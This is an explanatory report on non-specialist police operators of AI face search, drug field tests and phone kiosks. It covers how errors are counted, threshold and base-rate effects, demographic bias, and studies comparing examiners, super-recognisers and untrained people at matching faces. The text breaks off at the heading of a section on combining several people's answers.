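# Non-specialists operating AI analysis tools in criminal investigations: errors, safeguards and responsibility

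## The tools, the people who run them and how errors are counted

Police investigators in many countries now operate forensic and analytical tools that laboratories or specialist units used to run. A detective searches a still from a shop camera against a database of faces, a patrol officer tests a powder at the roadside, and a constable plugs a seized phone into a kiosk at the station. Some of the tools use machine learning and some do not. The operator is the person who runs the tool and reads its output. A non-specialist is an operator without tested competence in the forensic task the tool performs, while an examiner has trained in that task and passed tests in it. A non-specialist may be a very good detective and may have taken the vendor's course, but no one can infer from either how often that officer picks the wrong face.

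### Face search, field kits and phone kiosks

Face search software compares a picture of an unknown person, the probe image, with a database of known faces and returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. Police mostly use it after the event, as when an officer submits a still of a robber whom nobody recognises. British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any match to the investigating officer, who must review it again and look for other evidence.

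Under the NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), a detective sends a picture and a case number to a dedicated unit. A facial recognition investigator there chooses the probe image, runs the search and compares features one by one. Colleagues review the choice, and a supervisor approves it before a report goes back to the detective. Commercial services let investigators run the same kind of search themselves. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that seven federal agencies began using such services without requiring any training, and that six of them ran about 60,000 searches with no training requirement in place. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed face recognition training. The FBI has required training since December 2023, and US Customs and Border Protection has told its staff to stop using the two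 services it had.

The most common field kit for drugs is a colour test, which uses chemistry and no AI. The officer drops a sample into a small pouch of chemicals, waits, and compares the colour with a chart. A chemist at the US Drug Enforcement Administration devised the first kits in 1973, and Miller, Heaton and Sturges (2023), in *Guilty until Proven Innocent*, estimate from a national survey that about 773,000 US drug arrests a year involve one. Colour tests are relevant here because companies now sell AI analysers to replace them, and because they are the best-measured case of ordinary officers reading a forensic result. Laboratories have re-tested some of the samples, though Miller and colleagues stress that the true error rate is still unknown.

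One such analyser is New Zealand's Lumi. The officer lays the sample on a handheld scanner, which shines near-infrared light on it and sends the reading to a remote server. A model trained on more than 600,000 scans then identifies the drug, and the result appears on the officer's phone, according to *Lumi™ Drug Scan*, published by the country's science ministry, MBIE. The American firm 908 Devices sells a rival, NIRLab, which Police Magazine's *908 Devices Acquires NIRLAB AG, Expanding Its Narcotics Detection Portfolio* (2026) describes as "AI-powered". On its *NIRLab* product page, the company promises that officers need "no specialized training" and states that Colorado "banned arrests based solely on colorimetric tests" in March 2026. The bill that the Colorado House passed that February was narrower. Under it, officers must issue a summons instead of making an arrest when they have used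 a colour test and suspect only the lowest-level possession offences, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorimetric Field Drug Tests in Drug Possessions* (2026).

Digital evidence makes up the remaining group. Only small high-tech crime units used to examine computers. Most forces in England and Wales now also have kiosks, terminals on which a frontline officer can preview a phone and copy data from it. Officers usually use them for triage, which means sorting devices, files or tips to decide what a person examines first, or at all. In *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022), HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, judged kiosk examinations "generally the least reliable" of three levels of extraction. It also found that many forces could not say how many trained kiosk operators they had. One interviewee called the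 situation "the wild west". A kiosk need not contain any AI. Image classifiers and language models sort the data after extraction, so they cannot analyse a message that the kiosk failed to copy.

### Why police moved the work

Backlogs are the strongest argument for letting non-specialists examine devices. In August 2022 about 25,000 devices were waiting in the digital forensic units of England and Wales, up from about 19,000 two years earlier, and some forces took up to 18 months to start examining a low-priority device. Inspectors heard of a girl raped at seven who was nine by the time the digital evidence came back and police could charge the suspect. Delay can also leave dangers undiscovered, since nobody knows what a phone contains until someone looks. An initial examination by a non-specialist can shorten the queue, though HMICFRS said that kiosks shorten it only where forces manage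 them properly.

Speed and cost matter more for the other tools. A colour test costs a couple of dollars and gives an answer at the scene, while a handheld Raman spectrometer, which is more selective and identifies a compound by how it scatters laser light, can cost $20,000. New Zealand's police asked for a scanner because they also wanted officers to stop handling unknown substances and to keep the sample intact. In Bristol, Virginia, a police official quoted in Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* wanted face search for "faster potential investigative leads" and promised to drop it if it proved of no value. That condition is sensible because face searches can produce few leads. BridgeDetroit reported that one of the nine searches Detroit police ran in a recent year produced a lead.

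Automation can also increase throughput, treat similar cases more uniformly and leave more time for hard ones, according to *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, a review of automation in policing (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021). The review also points out that uniformity can spread prejudice. A prejudiced caseworker who handles twelve cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year, while the same prejudice in software that 300 caseworkers must use affects up to 900,000.

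### Leads and evidence

Police answer most worries about non-specialist use by saying the result is only an investigative lead, which may direct further inquiry but does not establish identity or guilt. Evidence, by contrast, is material a court can weigh as proof. The NYPD tells its detectives that a possible match does not by itself give probable cause, the reasonable ground for belief that US law requires before an arrest. The Home Office classes search results as intelligence and "not evidential". The Department of Justice advises US forces not to identify anyone from a face search result alone, and the Bristol official wanted officers to treat such a result like an anonymous tip.

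The distinction is sound, but a printed warning does not enforce it, and whether a result remains a lead depends on what the next person in the chain does with it. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, argues that police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests that followed a face search. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with drug kits. A colour test is a presumptive test, a quick field test whose result a laboratory must confirm, and manufacturers generally say so in the instructions. Yet in many US jurisdictions a positive result is enough for an arrest, a charge and even a guilty plea, and 89% of the prosecutors whom Miller and colleagues surveyed said that their offices permit guilty pleas without laboratory confirmation. 908 Devices advertises its scanner's printed report as "warrant ready".

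### Counting errors

A false positive is a match or positive result that is wrong: the software or the operator picks an innocent person, or a kit turns blue for a legal powder. A false negative is a true match or a piece of evidence that the tool or operator misses. Many tools trade one error against the other through a threshold, the score above which the tool reports a match. The UK's measurement institute tested the Police National Database software at five thresholds, using about 3,500 searches for people who were in a database of 180,000 images and about 3,900 for people who were not. For every 1,000 searches of each kind, the rates in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) work out as follows:

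| Threshold | Person in the database: searches that missed the right face | Person not in the database: searches that returned somebody |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

With no threshold, the software returns the nearest faces in the database, so every search for someone who is not in it produces a list made up entirely of other people who resemble the probe image. The Home Office's figure, that the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches, applies only when the true match is in the database. Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs will disclose the threshold in use, but on the laboratory's figures a rate above 99% implies a setting of about 0.80 or lower.

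Police chiefs faced this trade-off in 2024, when they raised the threshold after learning that the software gave more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from internal documents that the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, that forces complained of lost leads, and that the chiefs reversed the change within about a month. Neither percentage separates correct matches from wrong ones, so the drop doesn't show how many useful leads were lost.

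A low error rate per comparison can still produce many false matches when a search covers a large database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from around the world, sets the threshold in one of its tests so that 0.003% of comparisons between two different people produce a false match. At that rate, a single search of a database of 19 million photographs would produce about 570 false matches. Test photographs are also easier to match than those in casework. The National Physical Laboratory used clear photographs of cooperative volunteers, and the Federation of American Scientists warns in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* that error rates on surveillance images can be far higher than published results suggest. The College of Policing (2022) tells British forces to treat NIST's results as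 a starting point and to measure their own software on realistic data.

Even a realistic test of the software would leave out the operator. The National Physical Laboratory expressly excluded any correction by the officers who review the list. Those officers can remove the tool's errors or add their own, and two biases make them more likely to add errors. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, as when an operator sees a face at the top of a ranked list and starts by assuming that it is probably the person they are looking for. Contextual bias is letting irrelevant case information change a judgement about the evidence, as when an operator reads that a candidate has a record for burglary and then sees a stronger likeness to the burglar in the picture.

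Colour tests show why it helps to separate the tool's errors from the operator's. Some kits now come with a phone app that reads the colours for the officer, but the pouch is, as a source told Police Magazine, "still a basic colorimetric test using chemistry". The app can stop an officer from misreading a colour, but it cannot prevent a false positive when a legal substance turns the pouch the same colour as cocaine does.

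What matters to the person on the receiving end is the combined error of tool, operator and decision.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two operators each run 1,000 face searches with the same software, threshold and database. For each operator, the culprit is in the database in 300 searches and not in the other 700.

In the 300 searches where the culprit is on file, Operator A picks the right face 60% of the time, a wrong face 20% of the time and nobody in the rest. In the 700 searches where the culprit is not on file, A picks somebody 40% of the time. That gives 180 right picks and 340 wrong ones (60 with the culprit on file and 280 without), so 35% of A's 520 picks are right.

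Operator B's rates are 75%, 10% and 15%, which give 225 right picks and 30 + 105 = 135 wrong ones. So 225 of B's 360 picks are right, or 62.5%. A benchmark of the software would give both operators the same score.

Most of B's advantage comes from declining to pick anyone when the culprit is not on file. If A matched B only in this respect, the share of A's picks that are correct would rise from 35% to 52%. Matching only B's skill when the culprit is on file would raise it to 42%. Training that uses only exercises with a right answer on the list would therefore miss the more valuable part of the skill.

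The share also depends on something neither operator controls, the base rate, which here means how often the culprit is in the database at all. Let p be that proportion, h and w an operator's rates of right and wrong picks when he is there, and f the rate of picks when he is not. The share of picks that are right is then p·h ÷ [p·(h + w) + (1 − p)·f]. With both operators' skill unchanged, it moves like this:

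| Culprit in the database, per 1,000 searches | Operator A: right picks | Operator B: right picks |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 360 of 640 (56%) | 450 of 570 (79%) |
| 300 | 180 of 520 (35%) | 225 of 360 (62.5%) |
| 100 | 60 of 440 (14%) | 75 of 220 (34%) |
| 20 | 12 of 408 (3%) | 15 of 164 (9%) |

At 20 in 1,000, even the better operator is wrong about ten times for every time they are right. A bigger database only partly solves this, because it is more likely to include the culprit but also holds more look-alikes. Adensamer and Klausner note that searches of growing biometric databases tend to turn up suspects even when the perpetrator is missing from them. The same arithmetic applies to roadside drug tests. If an officer tests every white powder in every stopped car, a larger share of the positive results will be false than if the officer tests only when there is other reason for suspicion,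 even if the kit is the same and the results are read equally well.

The decision comes last. If investigators follow up every pick in the 300-in-1,000 case, keep all the correct ones and discard four in five of the wrong ones, A's wrong picks fall from 340 to 68 and B's from 135 to 27. The quality of that check can therefore matter as much as the operator's skill at comparing faces, provided the check uses evidence other than the face. An alibi or a phone record can clear a look-alike. A witness shown the same photograph may well agree that it looks like the culprit, because it was listed for that resemblance.

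## Setting up a face search

The two operators in the invented example used the same software, threshold and database, but in real work someone has to choose them. The operator also picks a frame from the footage, decides whether to crop or edit it, and may decide how many candidates to ask for. These choices determine which faces appear on the screen before anyone compares them.

### What a similarity score means

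The software first finds a face in the picture and locates the eyes so that it can align every face the same way. A neural network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the network on many photographs of known people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

The software compares the probe image's list with the stored list for every face in the database and sorts the results by similarity. One common measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the lists' magnitudes: Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²). The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, with lists of three numbers, a probe of (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 against (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0.48 against (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the first face ranks higher.

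A score of "93 percent" on the screen measures how alike two lists of numbers are, on a scale the vendor chose. It isn't a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The scales differ so much that the same figure can be strong evidence in one system and weak in another. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, used a research model called ArcFace and set its threshold at 0.356, the score that about one in 10,000 pairs of different people reach. A vendor who stretched ArcFace's scale to run from 0 to 100 would display that score as 68 percent. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database software, no picture of a different person scored above 0.90, so a 0.93 there was better evidence than "93 percent" suggests. But the laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, and casework pictures are rarely as clear as the ones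 it used.

To convert a score into a chance of identity, the operator would need to know how often strangers reach that score in a search of that size with a picture of that quality, and how often the culprit is on file (the base rate). If the culprit is on file in 300 of 1,000 searches, the laboratory's error rates at a threshold of 0.80 give 297 searches that return the right face and 19 that return only strangers, so 94% of the searches that return anyone include the culprit. If the culprit is on file in 20 of 1,000, the same threshold gives 20 searches with the right face and 26 with only strangers, and the share falls to 43%.

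### Choosing and preparing the probe image

A trained operator picks the frame from the footage in which the face is largest, sharpest, most evenly lit and closest to facing the camera, then decides whether it is good enough to search. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, a group of US police leaders, tells forces in its guidelines to make that second judgement. In the Michigan search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, staff had three stills with few pixels on the face, rated their quality as poor, and searched anyway.

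Resolution is usually measured by the number of pixels between the centres of the pupils. According to US forensic guidance, face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels, while a European standard for CCTV sets a minimum of 25. The National Physical Laboratory's test pictures had about 200.

Merino and colleagues tested how well people compare faces at lower resolutions. They took police mugshots with about 100 pixels between the pupils, shrank one picture in each pair to 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels between the pupils, and enlarged it again so that both appeared at the same size. A hundred students and university staff with no training in comparing faces then judged 320 pairs, half of which showed the same man, with 15 seconds for each. The researchers chose difficult pairs because a candidate list is full of faces that the software scores as similar. They also ran ArcFace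 on the same pairs.

| Pixels between the pupils | People: correct | People: certainty | Software: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

In the certainty column, a definite answer counts as 1, a "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0. At 10 pixels, people did no better than chance but felt almost as sure as at 30 pixels. They also answered faster, perhaps because there was less to examine.

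The software was still right about 95% of the time at 10 pixels. A force that sets its minimum image quality by what the software can handle will therefore accept pictures that its operators cannot check. The operator may reject the right face or, worse, confirm a look-alike. Even at 30 pixels, participants failed to tell the men apart in nearly a third of the pairs that showed two different men.

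Trained examiners would probably do better at the higher resolutions, but training does not restore missing detail. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best surveillance pictures to 45–54% on the worst. Real footage also has steep camera angles and motion blur, unlike shrunken mugshots.

Some editing is useful. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a small second face in the background caused false matches, and in other pictures the software could not find the eyes. The laboratory marked the eye positions by hand in 28 such pictures and ran the searches again. An operator who doesn't check for these problems may get a candidate list for a bystander, or conclude that the culprit is not on file when the software never processed the face. Cropping out the bystander and marking the eyes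 fixes these problems.

Enlarging a picture adds no information, as the participants who saw enlarged pictures found. Tools that sharpen a face with AI alter the face itself by filling gaps with plausible detail learned from other people's faces, so the search may be partly for someone who doesn't exist. The operator should keep the original, log each edit, and compare every candidate with the original, not the edited version.

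### Choosing a database

The operator first needs to check whether the culprit could plausibly be in the database. Custody photographs cover only people whom police have detained, while the Michigan search ran against about 49 million images, including current and expired driving licences. Some databases serve a particular purpose. In 2023–24, Police Scotland ran 3,813 probe images against the Police National Database and another 193 against a separate database of child abuse images, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

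Searching a larger database with the same picture tends to turn up more look-alikes, and closer ones. If the chance that a random stranger reaches a given similarity score is q, the chance that at least one of N strangers reaches it is 1 − (1 − q)^N, assuming that the comparisons are independent. If q is one in 10,000, that chance is 5% for 500 faces, 39% for 5,000 and 91% for 24,000.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that observed the same thing in real systems. As researchers added people to a database, the scores of wrong faces rose while the scores of right faces barely changed. The number of people in the same demographic group as the probe matters most, so doubling the number of men in a database makes little difference to a search for a woman. In the paper's own experiment, look-alikes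 from larger databases also misled more witnesses in photo lineups.

A trained operator therefore starts with the smallest database likely to include the culprit, widens the search only for a reason, and records how many faces the software compared. Looking for other photographs of the same candidate also helps. In the Michigan search, Williams's expired licence photograph came ninth on one program's list. His current one was also in the database but was not on that list, and neither photograph was on the second program's list. Such a disagreement is a reason to doubt the match, though it doesn't prove that the candidate is innocent, since people change and pictures vary.

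Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the police inspectorate has urged British forces not to close an investigation until they have checked its images against the national database and other relevant ones. Following this advice should help forces catch some culprits they now miss, but it may also lead to more searches that use poor images or look for culprits who aren't in the databases.

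### How many candidates to ask for

Most systems let someone set the number of faces on the list. A longer list gives the right face more chances to appear, but whether that helps depends on the picture. In the National Physical Laboratory's test with clear photographs, the right face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches and second in two more, and the software could not process the remaining picture. The laboratory had allowed 200 candidates per search, so places 3 to 200 produced no correct identifications.

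Blurred stills push the right face further down the candidate list, which is the best argument for longer lists. But longer lists also make the operator's job harder. In an experiment by Heyer and colleagues (2018), face examiners employed by the Australian government reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks. Quicker judgements were also more accurate, so spending extra time on a long list may not make up for its length. Non-specialists are unlikely to do better than these professional examiners.

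The Michigan analyst had 486 candidates, 243 from each of two programs. A sensible default is a short list, perhaps 10 or 20, with a written reason for anything longer. The operator should also set the list length and the threshold before seeing any results, because someone who keeps lowering the threshold until a face appears will nearly always get one.

### The threshold on the UK's national database

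British police chiefs set the threshold as national policy, and their decision affected some groups more than others. The National Physical Laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets and searched for them among custody photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity. The table shows how many of every 1,000 searches returned a candidate when the person searched for was not in the database.

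| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 12 | 99 | 385 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 62 |
| Asian women | 0 | 30 | 209 |
| Asian men | 4 | 53 | 158 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 16 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the combined false match rates were 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The difference between the Black and Asian rates was not statistically significant, but both were significantly higher than the white rate. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 17% of the Black men who were on file, compared with 9.5% of the white men and 1% of the Asian men.

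A false match harms the person wrongly picked from the database, who usually resembles the probe in sex and ethnicity. The laboratory weighted its searches to match arrest figures, in which Black women are about 1% of the people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list. White men were still the largest group, at 29%, because police arrest many more of them.

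The size of these gaps on the live database is unknown. The database holds about a hundred times as many images as the test did, so strangers' faces will reach any given score more often. It is also not balanced by group. If it follows arrest figures, most of the faces in it belong to white men, so false matches for white men should increase the most. The gap between groups could then be narrower in live use than in the test, even though there would be more false matches overall.

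In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the chiefs accepted that the higher setting had greatly reduced the bias, but recorded complaints from forces that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". An empty list gives an officer nothing to check, and the searches sometimes help in serious cases. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* cites the investigation of a murder at the 2024 Notting Hill Carnival, in which a search supplied early leads, investigators corroborated them by other means, and courts convicted the suspects. The Home Office also relies on the two rounds of human review to catch wrong matches. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database.

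Critics reply that nobody has counted the people whom police questioned after a wrong match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The vendor, Cognitec, says police were running an old version, 5.5, and that later versions are more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

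The dispute depends on how many of the lost leads were right. The police could measure this by rerunning searches from cases they have since solved, at both thresholds, and counting how many culprits and how many innocent people drop off the list at the higher one. If most of the lost candidates were innocent, the higher threshold saved officers work. If many were culprits, the chiefs had a reason to return to the lower one, though they would still need to protect the groups who receive most of the false matches. Tests on clear photographs cannot settle this, because blurred stills score lower, so a strict threshold may remove more of the right faces in casework than in the laboratory.

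The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another vendor, Idemia, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. It planned operational tests for early 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the regulator audited five forces that use face recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. In November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the bodies that use these tools, and an independent oversight body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards.

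## Deciding whether two faces match

After the software returns a candidate list, the operator has to decide whether anyone on it is the person in the probe image. The operator has usually never met any of these people and can only compare images, often taken by different cameras in different years.

Matching strangers' faces is harder than most people expect. People recognise friends and relatives well, even in bad photographs, but that skill depends on already knowing the face. Untrained people misjudge 20 to 30% of pairs when they compare good, same-day photographs of strangers, as White, Phillips and colleagues note in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (2015).

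### Reviewing the list

The operator can pick a candidate, pick nobody or decide that the pictures are too poor to tell. If the culprit is on the list, picking someone else is a misidentification and picking nobody is a miss. If the culprit is not on the list, picking anyone is a false alarm. Misidentifications and false alarms are false positives, and misses are false negatives.

Staff at the Australian Passport Office do a similar job when they look for people applying for a second passport under another name. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues copied the office's procedure for an experiment in *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018). The operator sees the applicant beside one candidate at a time, rates each pair on a scale from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match", and then looks over all the candidates together before confirming.

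Examiners compare faces feature by feature, a method called morphological comparison. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an international body, publishes a standard list of features. *Forensic Facial Comparison*, a review of the method, recommends combining that list with a check of image quality and a four-step procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification).

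In the analysis step, the examiner studies each picture separately and notes which features are clear enough to use. The comparison then covers the shape of the face, the eyes, nose, mouth and ears, and marks such as scars and moles. In the evaluation, the examiner asks whether two pictures of the same person could differ in these ways. Cheeks hollow and earlobes droop with age, and a camera close to the face changes its apparent proportions. A differently shaped ear is harder to attribute to age or the camera. Similarities are weaker evidence than people expect, because many people have similar noses or jaws and the software chose the candidates for their resemblance to the probe. Finally, a second examiner verifies the conclusion.

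Forensic laboratories often report the result on an 11-point scale. It runs from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to 5 (extremely strong support for the same person), with 0 meaning inconclusive.

### How often people pick the wrong face

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested list review with real passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport images and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, this photograph was almost ten years older on average.

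Thirty-six students each judged 300 lists. They gave the right answer for 45% of the adults, 41% of the teenagers and young adults and 39% of the children. A student who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50%.

The researchers then compared three groups, allowing 18 seconds for each list. The 48 untrained people got 47.6% right, and the 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job got 48.1%. Seven specialist examiners, who compared faces in detail for much of their working day, got 69.1%.

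The examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else did, but they did better overall because they picked fewer wrong faces. Their misidentification rate was about 20 percentage points lower when the applicant was on the list, and their false alarm rate was about 25 points lower when the applicant was not. Operator B in the invented example also did better mostly by picking fewer wrong faces.

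Seven people are too few to measure the size of that gap reliably. But even the examiners gave wrong answers on about three lists in ten. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports a similar figure: professional examiners average about 30% errors on simulated searches, with pictures better than most that investigators have to use.

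### Aptitude

Some people are much better at matching faces than others in the same job. Among the passport staff who judged the eight-face lists, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

A year earlier, White, Kemp and colleagues had tested 49 passport officers in Sydney (*Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, 2014). In one test, 30 officers compared the faces of live volunteers with photographs on a laptop. They wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the valid ones. The task was easier than real passport work, because the valid photographs were only days old and the researchers had chosen each impostor from a small, varied group of students.

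In another test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs and did about equally well, although the officers took much longer. Across the tests, some officers made no mistakes, while a significant proportion scored below 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

One response is to test people and give the job to those who score best. Balsdon and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving 114 students two standard tests of face skill, a questionnaire about how well they recognise faces, and 80 lists of four candidates each. A week later the students judged 80 new lists. Those whose average test score in the first week was at least one standard deviation above the mean got 77.9% of the new lists right, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. They found the right face only slightly more often (78.1% against 74.5%) but made fewer false alarms (13.1% against 20.8%).

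A gain of seven points is modest, and some of the selected students scored below the group average in the second week. The standard tests also predicted performance on the lists poorly. Their scores had correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 with the second week's scores, compared with 0.60 for the first week's lists, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A force choosing operators should therefore test them on candidate lists like the ones they will see, and use enough lists to distinguish skill from luck.

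Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The Metropolitan Police, among others, has recruited them. *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance* (2025) compared 32 super-recognisers with 32 people of ordinary ability and found the super-recognisers better at perceiving, matching and remembering faces. These skills are partly separate, so someone who remembers faces well may not be good at comparing two photographs of a stranger.

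The label "super-recogniser" covers a range of ability. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, a strictly selected group did as well as professional examiners at comparing selfies with passport photographs, while a group chosen by looser criteria scored below the examiners but well above ordinary people. Researchers still have no agreed test for who qualifies and no firm estimate of how much better super-recognisers are, according to *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026). A force that claims to employ them should be able to show their test scores.

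### Experience

Length of service made no measurable difference to accuracy in any of the passport studies. The Sydney officers had served for more than eight years on average, and those with over twenty years did no better than recent recruits. The passport officers who judged the eight-face lists had served for between two months and 26 years and checked about 60 lists a day at work, and the researchers again found no link between service and accuracy.

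This is probably because the work gives little feedback. A passport officer who accepts a fraudulent photograph rarely finds out. A detective who picks a look-alike may find out if the person has an alibi, but an operator who only passes leads to colleagues may never hear what happened. Nobody reports back when the culprit was on the list but went unnoticed.

Real work also differs from the tests in how often the right face appears. White and colleagues put the applicant in half of their eight-face lists, whereas by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. People tend to overlook what they rarely see. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) reports that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare. An operator whose lists almost never contain the culprit may similarly become worse at noticing when one does, so such a test may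 overstate how many culprits the operator would find.

### Training

Training is the usual remedy for poor performance, and many agencies treat attending a course as proof of competence. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses from police, border, passport and intelligence agencies and a biometrics company. Every course taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, and most lasted a single day. Fewer than half told trainees that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, and only two cited studies of error rates.

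The researchers then tested trainees before and after four of the courses, and did the same with control groups who took unrelated training or training already known not to work.

| Course | Trainees | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | 30 students | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 people recruited online | No improvement on any of three tests |
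| Three days, face to face | 32 staff of a UK police service | 20 students | Small gains with good photographs, none with casework pictures |

After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had become more accurate, compared with 31% of a control group who took a course on conflict resolution. A short course can therefore do harm by making operators more confident in judgements that are no better than before.

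The three-day course was the most promising because it taught the examiners' method to people who needed it for their work. The trainees improved on a standard test and on another that used good photographs, some upside down. But when they compared mugshots with CCTV stills and other poor pictures from their own service, they scored 72%, and the untrained students scored 71%. The pictures may not have held enough detail for the method to work. The group was also small, so the test could have missed a slight benefit. However, the researchers calculated that their data were 12 times more likely if the course had no effect on this test than if it had one.

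People may still be able to learn the skill. Some experiments have improved untrained people's accuracy by directing them to particular features, telling them after each answer whether they were right, or having them work with someone better. Examiners get years of feedback and mentoring, along with far more rigorous teaching than a three-day course can offer. But the evidence doesn't support the assumption that a day in a classroom makes a non-specialist a competent operator. How many police users get even that much training depends on the rules about who may use the tools.

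### What examiners do differently

At a professional meeting at the FBI academy in 2014, White, Phillips and colleagues compared 27 forensic examiners with 14 other attendees, mostly managers and technical staff, and with 32 students. The researchers chose pairs of photographs that had proved difficult for both software and untrained people, and showed each pair for two or thirty seconds.

The examiners scored highest on every test, and their lead over the students was largest when they had thirty seconds. Turning the pictures upside down lowered their accuracy less than the students', which suggests that they relied more on separate features and less on an overall impression of the face. They were wrong about 7% of the time. The managers also beat the average for the general public on a standard test, so interest in the subject and motivation may explain part of the examiners' lead.

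Examiners and super-recognisers reach similar accuracy in different ways. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave five groups 20 hard face pairs from a forensic proficiency test. The scores in the table measure how well a person's ratings separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% means that every same-person pair got a higher rating than every different-person pair.

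| Group | Number tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Face recognition algorithms | 10 | 87.6% |
| Untrained people | 106 | 76.2% |

The untrained people included 65 London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. They are the group in this research most similar to the non-specialists who now run searches.

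On average, the super-recognisers took 1.1 hours to compare the 20 pairs and the examiners took 8.7 hours, or about 26 minutes a pair. At that rate, an examiner would need a full working day to check every face on a list of 20, so the examiners' method suits one or two remaining candidates better than a whole list.

The groups also made different mistakes. Super-recognisers tended to answer "same person", and many of their errors were wrong matches made with high confidence. The examiners never made a wrong match at the top two levels of confidence. They called nearly 10% of the pairs inconclusive, compared with 0.27% for the super-recognisers. These results support using super-recognisers to find possible matches quickly and examiners to check them. However, only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people, so the comparison of wrong matches is based on few faces.

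Examiners from neighbouring fields have some of the skill needed to match faces. *Jack of all trades, master of one* tested 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners in their own and each other's subjects. They beat novices outside their own field but did best within it. A fingerprint examiner who moves to face searches therefore starts ahead of a patrol officer but behind a face examiner. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) brought the tests closer to casework by extending them to masked faces, with 61 examiners and 39 professional teams.

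### Combining several people's answers

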